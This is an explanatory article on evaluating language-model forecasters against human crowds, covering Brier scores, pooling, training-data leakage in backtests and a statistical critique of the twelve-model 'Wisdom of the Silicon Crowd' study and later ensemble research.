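# Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd: ensembles of language models compared with human forecasting crowds

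## How probability forecasts are scored and pooled

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a strike begins before September. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for dozens of future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models (LLMs) in the same way. An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a user can ask it for a probability in plain words. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) pooled the answers of twelve LLMs to 31 tournament questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the pooled forecasts and those of a human crowd. How much this result means depends largely on how the forecasts are scored and what it takes to answer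 the questions well.

### One question and its fine print

In September 2023, users of the public forecasting platform Metaculus had to judge whether the US House of Representatives would vote before 1 October on a Republican's resolution to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. This is a binary question, meaning that the answer is either Yes or No. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, reprint the full text that forecasters saw. According to the background section, McCarthy had needed 15 ballots to win the post, House rules now let any single member call for a vote on his removal, and on 19 September a journalist claimed to have found a draft of such a resolution in a Capitol bathroom. Under the resolution criteria, which determine the answer, a Republican had to introduce the resolution and the House had to vote on it, both before 1 October, but it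 did not matter whether McCarthy survived the vote.

Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. The background information is only there to help, and the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. If events are too unclear to settle a question, the staff void it and no one receives a score.

The exact deadline mattered here. The page for Metaculus' *Will a vote on a Republican-introduced resolution to vacate the Speaker* (2023) shows a combined forecast of 1% from 83 forecasters, and the question resolved No. Two days after the deadline, the House removed McCarthy by 216 votes to 210, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, October 3rd, 2023*. A nearly identical question with a deadline of 4 October, Metaculus' *Will a vote on the motion to vacate be held*, therefore resolved Yes; its three forecasters had put the probability at 60%. The 83 forecasters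 had taken the date into account rather than misjudged the politics. A forecaster or language model that understood Republican infighting but overlooked the deadline would have done badly on the first question.

Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a Community Prediction, which is their median with more weight on recent forecasts. The platform hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. Users state their probabilities directly instead of trading on them as they would in a prediction market.

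### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy in this research is the Brier score. For one binary question it is

$$B = (f - o)^2,$$

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all questions gives the forecaster's score, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
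| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three people who forecast 60% on the 4 October question therefore scored 0.16 as a group. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, and any forecaster with real information should beat this baseline.

The score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure for rain forecasts that would give the forecaster no reason for "playing the system", that is, for announcing something other than what he expected. (His formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice today's binary figure.)

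A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get the best score on average by stating their true beliefs. It is easy to invent a rule that isn't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets a forecaster's score equal to the probability he or she gave to what happened, with higher scores being better. If the forecast is about rolling a six on a fair die, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average. A forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

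Under the Brier score the exaggeration costs something. Suppose the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*. The expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term is the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot reduce. The first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. For the die, reporting the true probability scores 0.139 on average, while reporting 5% scores 0.153 and 30% scores 0.157. Metaculus ranks its users by a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, but the studies discussed here use the Brier score.

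A proper score rewards forecasters, on average, for reporting the probabilities they believe, but a prize for first place does not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a contest winner who deliberately chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning, even though this made his individual probabilities less accurate. With enough entrants, whoever tops a leaderboard has probably taken some risks and been lucky.

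Because of the term *p*(1 − *p*), Brier scores also depend on how often the event happens. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate scores 0.25 on questions that are coin flips and 0.0475 on questions where the event happens one time in twenty. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Calibration is only half of accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the things rated at 30% happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one per cardinal, on whether he will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds, but useless. Suppose a better-informed observer gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%,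 and one of the five is elected. That observer's calibration is poor, because the events rated at 10% came true 20% of the time. Yet the forecast picked out the right group of men, and it earns a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the flat 1%.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Statisticians call this ability resolution, a word that also means the settling of a question. Brier noted the point in his own example, in which it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored a better 0.19.

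### Why a crowd beats most of its members

Pooling means combining several forecasts of one event into a single forecast. It tends to help because people have different information and make different mistakes. When their mistakes are independent, some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel, and Metaculus makes the same point when it says that crowd wisdom works provided the whole group is not biased in the same way.

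The median also resists outliers. Suppose three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60% and the mean is about 53%. If the third forecaster drops to 1%, the mean falls to 47% but the median remains 60%.

Simple pooling is hard to improve on. For years Metaculus also ran a more elaborate aggregate that calibrated and weighted each user individually. On questions that resolved in 2021 it scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction, and the platform has since retired it. Pooling only the best forecasters doesn't obviously help either. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a Metaculus analysis in which the pooled forecast of all users consistently beat that of the 5, 10 or 30 with the best records. So when researchers compare a language model with "the human crowd", they are comparing it with a forecast that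 is better than those of almost any individual in that crowd.

### Why the future is a clean test

Forecasting interests AI researchers partly because it is a test that a model cannot pass from memory. Every LLM has a training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Answers to questions about earlier events may already be in that data, a problem known as contamination. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example: a model that has seen commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose, instead of inferring from a 2021 statement by the US central bank that it was about to rise. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to an exam whose questions the student has seen beforehand. This cannot happen with questions about the future, because nobody knows the answers yet.

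The price is waiting months for the events. Many researchers backtest instead: they take questions that have already resolved and ask the model to forecast as if from an earlier date. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) contrasts forecasting with static benchmarks, on which models can score well through memorisation. For live questions the contrast holds. Backtests are another matter, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways for the answer to slip in:

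- The choice of questions can reveal it. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025, and that the question has resolved, can deduce No, because a Yes could not have arrived before 2026.
- Search engines ignore their own date limits. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returns results about US politics, an association that only the 2021 Capitol riot created.
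- Stated cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 for its model GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it produced the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting that month, though they concede it could have guessed.

Even a partial leak of the answers can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast some fraction of the way from its leak-free value towards the true outcome. Because the Brier score squares the error, moving the forecast halfway cuts the score to a quarter of its leak-free value, which is 75% of the improvement a full leak would give. They also show that the standard check, comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, cannot establish contamination. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved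 after their cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern that auditors interpret as leakage. A likely reason is that a model's training data is more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year.

A model with web search may find the human crowd's current forecast on a live question and repeat it, in which case its agreement with the crowd is little evidence of its own forecasting ability.

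### GPT-4 alone, and GPT-4 with the news

Schoenegger and Park ran the first of the two tests that led to the twelve-model study. They entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in the Metaculus tournament that included the McCarthy question. The tournament ran from July to early October 2023 and drew 843 participants. For each of the 23 binary questions, they gave GPT-4 the background and criteria, told it to act as a superforecaster (someone with a record of top accuracy in such tournaments), and recorded its first answer. They compared that answer with the human median at the end of the same day, when typically 37 people had forecast. Using the same day's median kept the comparison fair, because people revise their forecasts as news comes in and GPT-4 could not.

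GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions, and the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.003). GPT-4's advantage over the 0.25 earned by always answering 50% is not significant (p = 0.23). But with 23 questions and widely scattered scores, the test could easily miss a real advantage of 0.05, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is no better than a coin, as is often claimed. The evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the crowd is much stronger. Schoenegger and Park checked whether this was because GPT-4 kept its forecasts near 50%, and their data did not support that explanation. Outdated knowledge probably contributed, since a page of background is a poor substitute for reading the news.

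Halawi and colleagues worked on that problem. They first tested 14 models, without outside information, on 914 questions published on five platforms from June 2023 onwards. Most scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, a newer GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. They then built a system around GPT-4 that writes search queries, retrieves news articles from before the simulated forecast date, and summarises the 15 most relevant. Two versions of GPT-4, one with extra training on past answers that had beaten the crowd, read the summaries and make three forecasts each. The system combines the six forecasts using a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging.

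The system scored 0.179, about halfway between the best bare model and the crowd. Most of the gain came from news search. The system scored 0.206 without search or extra training, and 0.186 with search alone. No ablation removed only the pooling, so its contribution is unknown. The system scored slightly better than the crowd (0.240 against 0.247) on a selected 22% of forecasts, which were early ones with plenty of articles where the crowd was unsure. A weighted average of one part system to four parts crowd scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

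This was a backtest, and the questions in a backtest can reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early, such as whether Sudan would see a civil war before 2036. Knowing that such a question has already resolved is enough to infer the answer. These questions are too few to overturn the main result, and the system still trailed the crowd by 0.03.

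Neither test used a crowd of different models. Halawi and colleagues pooled six forecasts, all from versions of GPT-4. Schoenegger and Park entered one model and suggested that a larger and more varied ensemble might do better. Following that suggestion, Schoenegger and colleagues hypothesized that single models lose to human crowds at least partly because one model's forecast is being compared with the pooled forecasts of many people. They tested this on live questions, without building a news-search system around the models.

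## The experiment: twelve language models against a human crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues took their questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, after the earlier test of GPT-4 alone. The 31 binary questions ranged from whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024 to whether at least four of nine large European cities would have a white Christmas. Forecasters, including one of the paper's authors, wrote the questions, and Metaculus staff reviewed them. The team preregistered its main analyses, committing to the hypotheses and tests before seeing the data.

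### Collecting 1,007 forecasts

The researchers wanted a varied crowd. The models ranged from 7 billion to an estimated 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their developers came from six countries. But some of the twelve were closely related, which reduced the variety. GPT-4 took part both with and without Bing search, Google's PaLM 2 took part both directly and through the chatbot Bard, and Solar-0-70B is a variation of Llama-2-70B. Only GPT-4 with Bing, Bard and Cohere's Coral could search the internet. The other nine had to rely on their training data and the background section of each question.

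The researchers gave every model the same prompt. They described the model as a superforecaster with a strong record and asked it to weigh reasons for and against, consider similar past events and base rates, and then give a number between 0 and 100 with up to two decimals. They also instructed it to take a deep breath and work step by step. The background, resolution criteria and question followed, as they stood on Metaculus. The researchers chose this wording because it produced consistently formatted answers across models, rather than for accuracy, so a better prompt might have improved the scores.

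The researchers asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question's opening, through public web interfaces at default settings. They obtained 1,007 of the 1,116 possible forecasts. Some of the 109 missing forecasts were due to technical failures, mostly with Falcon-180B and PaLM 2. Others were due to refusals. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat often declined questions about armed conflict. The researchers also stopped using Bard on 6 December, when Google began moving it to a different model.

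Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd pools the forecasts for each question by taking a median, but it describes that median in two ways. The methods section defines it as the median of all available forecasts, up to 36 per question, and the discussion as the median of the models' own medians, up to twelve per question. The two should usually be close, because a model that answered a question normally did so three times, but they can differ.

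For the human forecast, the researchers recorded the public median on Metaculus at the end of the day they queried the models. If they queried the models on a question's first day, they waited until the end of the second day so that more people could take part.

### The preregistered results

The first test compared the LLM crowd with a baseline of forecasting 50% on every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The LLM crowd's average score was 0.20, which is significantly better (p = 0.026, or 0.039 after correcting for testing three hypotheses). The second test compared the LLM crowd with the human crowd, which scored 0.19. The difference was not significant (p = 0.85).

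The averages conceal quite different patterns, as the distributions in Schoenegger and colleagues' preprint show:

| Brier score over 31 questions | LLM crowd | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.198 | 0.190 |
| Standard deviation | 0.121 | 0.189 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Best question | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Worst question | 0.49 | 0.77 |

A forecast scores 0.04 if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, and 0.49 if it gave it 30%. So the LLM crowd's forecasts stayed between 20% and 80% on all 31 questions. The human crowd's forecasts were more extreme. It was sometimes almost certain and right, and once gave the actual outcome only 12%.

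This difference in boldness affects the first test. The paper doesn't test the human crowd against the 50% baseline, but the mean and standard deviation it reports are enough to do so, and they give t ≈ −1.8 and p ≈ 0.09. The human crowd therefore did *not* significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, even though its average score was slightly better than the LLM crowd's. Its scores varied more, and with 31 questions that was enough to make the result non-significant. This doesn't show that the models had skill and the people had none. It does mean that beating the baseline is weak evidence of parity with humans, since a cautious forecaster passes this test more easily than a bold one with the same average.

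### Sixty per cent, more often than not

The models' individual forecasts had a mean of 57% and a median of 60%, although only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models show a form of acquiescence bias, people's tendency to favour "yes" when filling in questionnaires, regardless of the question.

"Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" reports t(1006) = 86.20 for the comparison of the average forecast with 50, which is a mistake. That value fits a comparison with 0.5, as if someone had entered the midpoint as a fraction and the forecasts as percentages. The paper's printed figures give a t of about 11 for the comparison with 50. That would still be very strong evidence of a difference if the 1,007 forecasts were independent, but they aren't, because they come from twelve models answering 31 questions.

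The test shows only that the models' forecasts leaned above 50%. Whether they leaned too far depends on the outcomes of just 31 questions. If each question had a 57% chance of resolving Yes, 14 or fewer of them would still do so about 12% of the time. The narrow range of the models' answers is more persuasive. About 40% of all forecasts were 60%, 65% or 70%. There were 38 forecasts of 50% and none of 49% or 51%, although the prompt allowed two decimals. People favour round numbers too, and rounding alone does little harm to accuracy, but the pattern suggests that the models were choosing from a small set of numbers.

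The pooled forecasts showed the same habit. On 18 of the 31 questions, the pool scored either 0.12 or 0.36. A score of 0.12 results from a forecast of 65% if the event happens or 35% if it doesn't, and a score of 0.36 results from a forecast of 60% if the event doesn't happen or 40% if it does. The questions with a score of 0.36 include whether the Conservatives would hold the English parliamentary seat of Mid Bedfordshire and whether George Weah would win re-election as president of Liberia. The LLM crowd gave each of them a 60% chance, and both lost. The human crowd was little closer, at 50% and 60% respectively.

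Schoenegger and colleagues also describe the LLM crowd as overconfident and most of the models as poorly calibrated. They use "overconfident" to mean that the crowd's probabilities were higher than the rate at which events occurred, which is the same lean towards Yes. The word more often means that forecasts are too close to 0 or 100%, but that meaning would not fit well here because the crowd's forecasts all stayed between 20% and 80%.

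Their measure of calibration sorts forecasts into groups by probability, compares the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened, and averages the squared gaps:

$$CI = \sum_{k} w_k\,(a_k - r_k)^2.$$

The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* is group *k*'s share of all forecasts, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the group's average forecast, and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the share of its events that happened. An index of zero means perfect calibration. The LLM crowd's index was 0.041, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points between a group's average forecast and the share of its events that happened. Small samples produce large gaps by luck. If the index rests on 31 pooled forecasts in, say, five groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.035. So 31 questions are hardly enough to establish the finding, though it may be right.

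### How much difference could 31 questions have missed?

A p-value of 0.85 shows that the data are compatible with no difference in accuracy between the two crowds, not that the crowds are equally accurate. The data may also be compatible with a large difference. The paper doesn't give an interval for the difference, but its printed figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.07 to +0.09 for the LLM crowd's score minus the human crowd's. The LLM crowd might therefore have been better by more than the human crowd's entire lead over the 50% baseline, or worse by an even larger amount.

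The published test also treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different questions. A paired test would suit the data better because both crowds answered the same 31 questions. It would take the difference between the crowds' scores on each question and test whether the average difference is zero. This removes the difficulty the crowds shared on each question, which usually narrows the interval. The preprint lists both scores for every question, so anyone can run this test. Schoenegger (2024) also posted the study's data in *LLM Crowd Forecasting*.

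The paired test gives an average difference of 0.008, t(30) ≈ 0.19, and almost the same interval as before. Pairing didn't narrow the interval because the two crowds' scores were almost uncorrelated. Surprisingly, questions that were hard for people were no harder than usual for the models. My best guess, which fits the data, is that a crowd that gives a probability of 60% or 65% on most questions gets a score that depends mainly on which way they resolve.

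The near-tie in the averages also depends on very few questions. The human crowd was closer to the truth on 19 questions and the LLM crowd on 11, with one tie. That split is not significant either (p ≈ 0.2), but it looks less like parity than 0.20 against 0.19 does. The LLM crowd caught up through a handful of large human misses. The three questions that most favoured each side were these, with probabilities worked out from the printed scores:

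| Question | LLM crowd's probability for the actual outcome | Human crowd's |
|---|---|---|
| Would the US Supreme Court decide before 2024 whether to hear the presidential immunity case? | 70% | 12% |
| Would a major shipping company announce a return to the Red Sea before 2024? | 65% | 20% |
| Would the UN extend its Congo mission with a ceiling above 11,000 troops? | 65% | 35% |
| Would NASA re-establish communications with Voyager 1 before 2024? | 40% | at least 93% |
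| Would the president of Harvard or MIT announce a departure before 2024? | 40% | 78% |
| Would at least four of nine European cities have a white Christmas? | 40% | 68% |

Without the first two questions, the human crowd would have scored about 0.15 and the LLM crowd 0.20. It is unfair to drop one side's worst misses, and the difference would still not be significant (t ≈ 1.7). But the result is imprecise if two questions can change it this much.

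Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test, which they had not preregistered. Such a test checks whether the data rule out any difference, in either direction, larger than researchers are willing to ignore. They set this margin at half a standard deviation, conventionally a "medium" effect, which came to 0.081 Brier points. The data ruled out larger differences (p = 0.017 on one side and 0.040 on the other). The 95% interval reaches slightly beyond the margin because the test corresponds to a narrower 90% interval.

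The 0.081 margin is too wide, because it treats the human crowd's entire measured advantage over the 50% baseline, 0.06, as too small to matter. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* made this objection in September 2024. It added that the margin is also larger than the difference between pooled superforecasters, at 0.146, and all participants in the same forecasting project, at 0.195. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems and discloses that much of its work would be obsolete if simple LLM forecasters were superhuman.

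FutureSearch overstates its case when it says that the human crowd would count as equivalent to always answering 50%, because the human scores vary too much to pass a formal equivalence test against that baseline. Its objection to the equivalence margin still holds, because "Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" counts the LLM crowd's lead of 0.05 over the baseline as a success and so cannot also count a gap of 0.08 between the crowds as negligible. The published version concedes that the bounds are wide and that it cannot identify a narrow null effect.

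The test had already changed once. In the preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues gave a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, about 0.016 points, but the statistics printed beside it fit a margin of about 0.1 points. In the acknowledgements, they thank Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, who wrote the FutureSearch critique with two others, for helping to find and correct a coding error in the test.

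If scores varied as much as they did in this tournament, an experiment with 31 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if the gap were at least about 0.12. GPT-4's deficit of 0.13 in the previous tournament was that large. Researchers now more typically argue about smaller gaps, like the 0.03 that Halawi and colleagues found between their news-reading system and the human crowd. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with the same reliability would take roughly 440 questions.

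### The human crowd in its first days

The "925 human forecasters" that the abstract compares with the LLMs are all the people who made at least one forecast in the tournament. They could choose how many questions to answer, and the paper doesn't report how many people had answered each question when the researchers recorded the median. In the previous tournament, the typical number at that point was 37.

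As in the GPT-4 test, same-day medians kept the comparison fair, but they came from early in the human forecasting, when few people had done much research and hardly anyone had revised a forecast. According to the preprint, the human medians collected later, for a second study, were more accurate. The result therefore applies to a crowd's first impressions and is little evidence of how the models would compare with the Metaculus forecast a month later.

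Metaculus was still hiding the crowd's forecast on 15 of the 31 questions when the researchers collected their data. Hiding the forecast keeps people's errors more independent but deprives them of a good starting point. On the other 16 questions, a model with internet access could in principle have found the human median and repeated it, a problem that Paleka and colleagues call piggybacking. Only three of the twelve models had internet access, so this could not have moved the pooled median very far.

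The human crowd did surprisingly badly in this study. One tournament earlier, Schoenegger and Park had measured its score at 0.07, which easily beat the 50% baseline (t = −10.69). GPT-4 alone scored 0.20 then, the same as the twelve-model crowd did now, so most of the change from a clear human win to a tie came from the human crowd's worse score. Scores on different questions are not strictly comparable, and the later questions may have been harder for people, though apparently not for GPT-4, which improved to 0.15. The human crowd may also have been unlucky, since two questions contributed heavily to its average.

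The models' performance still has some value, because the crowd beat the 50% baseline on questions whose answers nobody knew, even though nine of the twelve models could not look up the news. FutureSearch points out that the pooled forecast would usually have missed recent developments. When FutureSearch tried the prompt on a newer model with web access, asking whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, the model didn't check whether they had already done so.

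Schoenegger and colleagues defend the small sample by noting that a backtest would have given them many more questions but risked leaked answers. Live questions removed that risk and supplied human forecasts from the same days. Paleka and colleagues also call live testing the gold standard. Schoenegger and colleagues name the number of questions as the study's central limitation, and the effective number was probably smaller than 31. Six questions concerned Israel or Hamas and two more concerned the Red Sea, so a forecaster who misjudged that war could have lost points on several questions at once.

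## When averaging several models improves a forecast

The twelve-model study started from the idea that language models forecast better as a crowd. Its own scores give this little support. The LLM crowd scored 0.20, better than nine of its twelve members, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | 0.16 |
| Bard | 0.19 |
| LLM crowd | 0.20 |
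| Falcon-180B, Claude 2 | 0.21 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, Llama-2-70B | 0.25 |
| Coral | 0.38 |

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that, after correcting for multiple tests, they could not show that the crowd outperformed its members. GPT-4's lead over the crowd isn't established either, because Coral was the only model that differed significantly from any other. But someone choosing a single model in October 2023 would probably have chosen GPT-4, and judging by its published scores, it beat the 50% baseline far more clearly than the crowd did (t ≈ −5, against −2.35 for the crowd).

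The individual models' average score was 0.23, and pooling their forecasts improved on that by about 0.03. Roughly half of that improvement comes from Coral, whose bad forecasts raise the models' average error but hardly change the median forecast. Without Coral, the average score is 0.21.

The researchers also ranked the crowd's median forecast among the models' forecasts on each question. It came above the 50th percentile on 19 questions and exactly at it on eight. On any single question, the median beats half of the other forecasts and loses to half, because higher forecasts are better if the event happens and lower ones are better if it doesn't. The ranks therefore can't be evidence of a crowd effect, as the researchers suggest they might be. The ranks above 50% probably come from ties, which were common because the models often gave round numbers. A median can outperform most of its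 members only over many questions, because it is never among the worst forecasts, while most members sometimes are.

### The arithmetic of averaging

For a mean, there is an exact formula for the gain. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994, and Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply it to language models. If *n* forecasters give probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* with mean *p̄*, and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

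$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. This follows from writing each member's error as (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *y*), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms disappear because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

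Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their mean forecast, 0.6, has a squared error of only 0.16. The difference always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.06, so the mean forecast has a lower squared error than the models do on average unless they all give the same forecast. In this example, its error is still much higher than the best model's 0.01.

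Over a whole set of questions, the mean beats the best model only if the variance between the models' forecasts is larger than the gap in score between the average model and the best one. In the twelve-model study that gap was about 0.08. The variance of all 1,007 forecasts was only 0.044 (a standard deviation of 21 percentage points), and part of that came from differences between questions, so the variance between models was even smaller. A plain mean of the twelve models would therefore have scored roughly 0.18 at best, which is worse than GPT-4 alone.

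The formula does not hold for the median, which the study used to combine forecasts. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.49 for the median and 0.25 for the mean, compared with an average of 0.33 for the individual forecasts.

A crowd benefits from a member that is about as accurate as the others but goes wrong on different questions. More disagreement does not necessarily make the crowd more accurate. If the forecasts in the first example are changed to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the spread rises from 0.06 to 0.107, but the members' average error rises by the same amount, so the mean still scores 0.16. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) makes this point and cites forecasting data in which groups with more spread had larger errors.

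### How similar the models' mistakes are

A second formula puts a number on this. Take *n* forecasters who are equally good and have no systematic bias. Each one's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

More forecasters shrink the second term but not the first. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, use an equivalent formula for the number of independent forecasters that a correlated group is worth, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For twelve forecasters:

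| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Worth this many independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08σ² | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.27σ² | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.54σ² | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 0.79σ² | 1.3 |

The last row uses a measured correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus and compared their errors. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data made almost no difference. By the formula, averaging three such models lowers the Brier score by about 15%, and averaging any number of them could lower it by at most 23%.

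Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with people, whose errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison is shaky, partly because the human figure comes from earlier research on different questions. Also, the error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so the outcome shifts everyone's errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answer 50% and 60% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share no mistaken belief. The models' correlation of 0.77 therefore overstates how alike their reasoning is, but it is still the right number for the formula, because averaging cannot remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

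Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the models share. All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Schoenegger and colleagues had found the same bias in their models.

Shared errors can make a group of models less accurate than its best member. Outside forecasting, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, against 90.5% for the best single model, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

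### Averaging people with machines

Human forecasters are one source of errors that differ from the models'. In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues used the same 31 questions but only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and asked each three times. After each forecast, they told the model the human crowd's median and invited it to revise. They also warned it in the prompt against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

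GPT-4 and Claude 2 both became more accurate when they revised their forecasts after seeing the human median. GPT-4's Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made larger revisions when their first forecasts were further from the median (r = 0.88 and 0.87), which is sensible. But simply averaging the model's first forecast with the human median was significantly more accurate than the model's own revision (p = 0.011 for GPT-4 and 0.001 for Claude 2).

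The accuracy of the plain average is unclear because the sentence that reports it is ambiguous and contains three scores, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.12. The revised forecasts scored 0.14 and 0.15, so the plain averages most likely scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The 0.12 may then be the score of the human medians alone. If so, the human medians were slightly more accurate alone than when averaged with either model's forecasts, though the paper doesn't make this comparison.

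The p-values are also too small, because the tests treat each model's 93 forecasts as independent when they are three runs on each of 31 questions. If a model's three runs were identical, the t-values would fall from 2.6 and 3.5 to about 1.5 and 2.0, and the result for GPT-4 would no longer be significant. It is safer to conclude that these two models gained nothing by deciding for themselves how much weight to give the crowd's forecast.

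Equal weights are not always best: the successful mixture in Halawi and colleagues' study gave the more accurate human crowd four-fifths of the weight.

### Different models or more runs of one

A forecaster who can run five forecasts per question could ask the best model five times or ask several models. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic compared these approaches on 113 binary questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. They used five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. Each model received the results of a news search and forecast every question three times. This was a backtest, but the models' training data ended before the tournament began.

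The researchers scored all 101 ways of dividing five places among the models, with at most three places for any one model. The best team had two places for the specially trained model and one each for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then removed each member in turn and looked for the best team without it. The scores are on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

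| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the others. GPT-5 and Gemini were close substitutes. The formula for the mean predicts this when members are about equally accurate, as these were.

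The limit of three places meant that the best team had to be a mixture. Another part of the study avoided this problem by varying the weights of three models freely, so that one model could have received all the weight. A mixture of Gemini, GPT-5 and the specially trained model still scored best. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. A bigger weakness is that the researchers chose the best team and measured its score on the same 113 questions, which biases the winner's score upward. They give no confidence intervals and describe the sizes of the differences as only indicative. A gap of 1.7 points on 113 questions could easily be due to chance.

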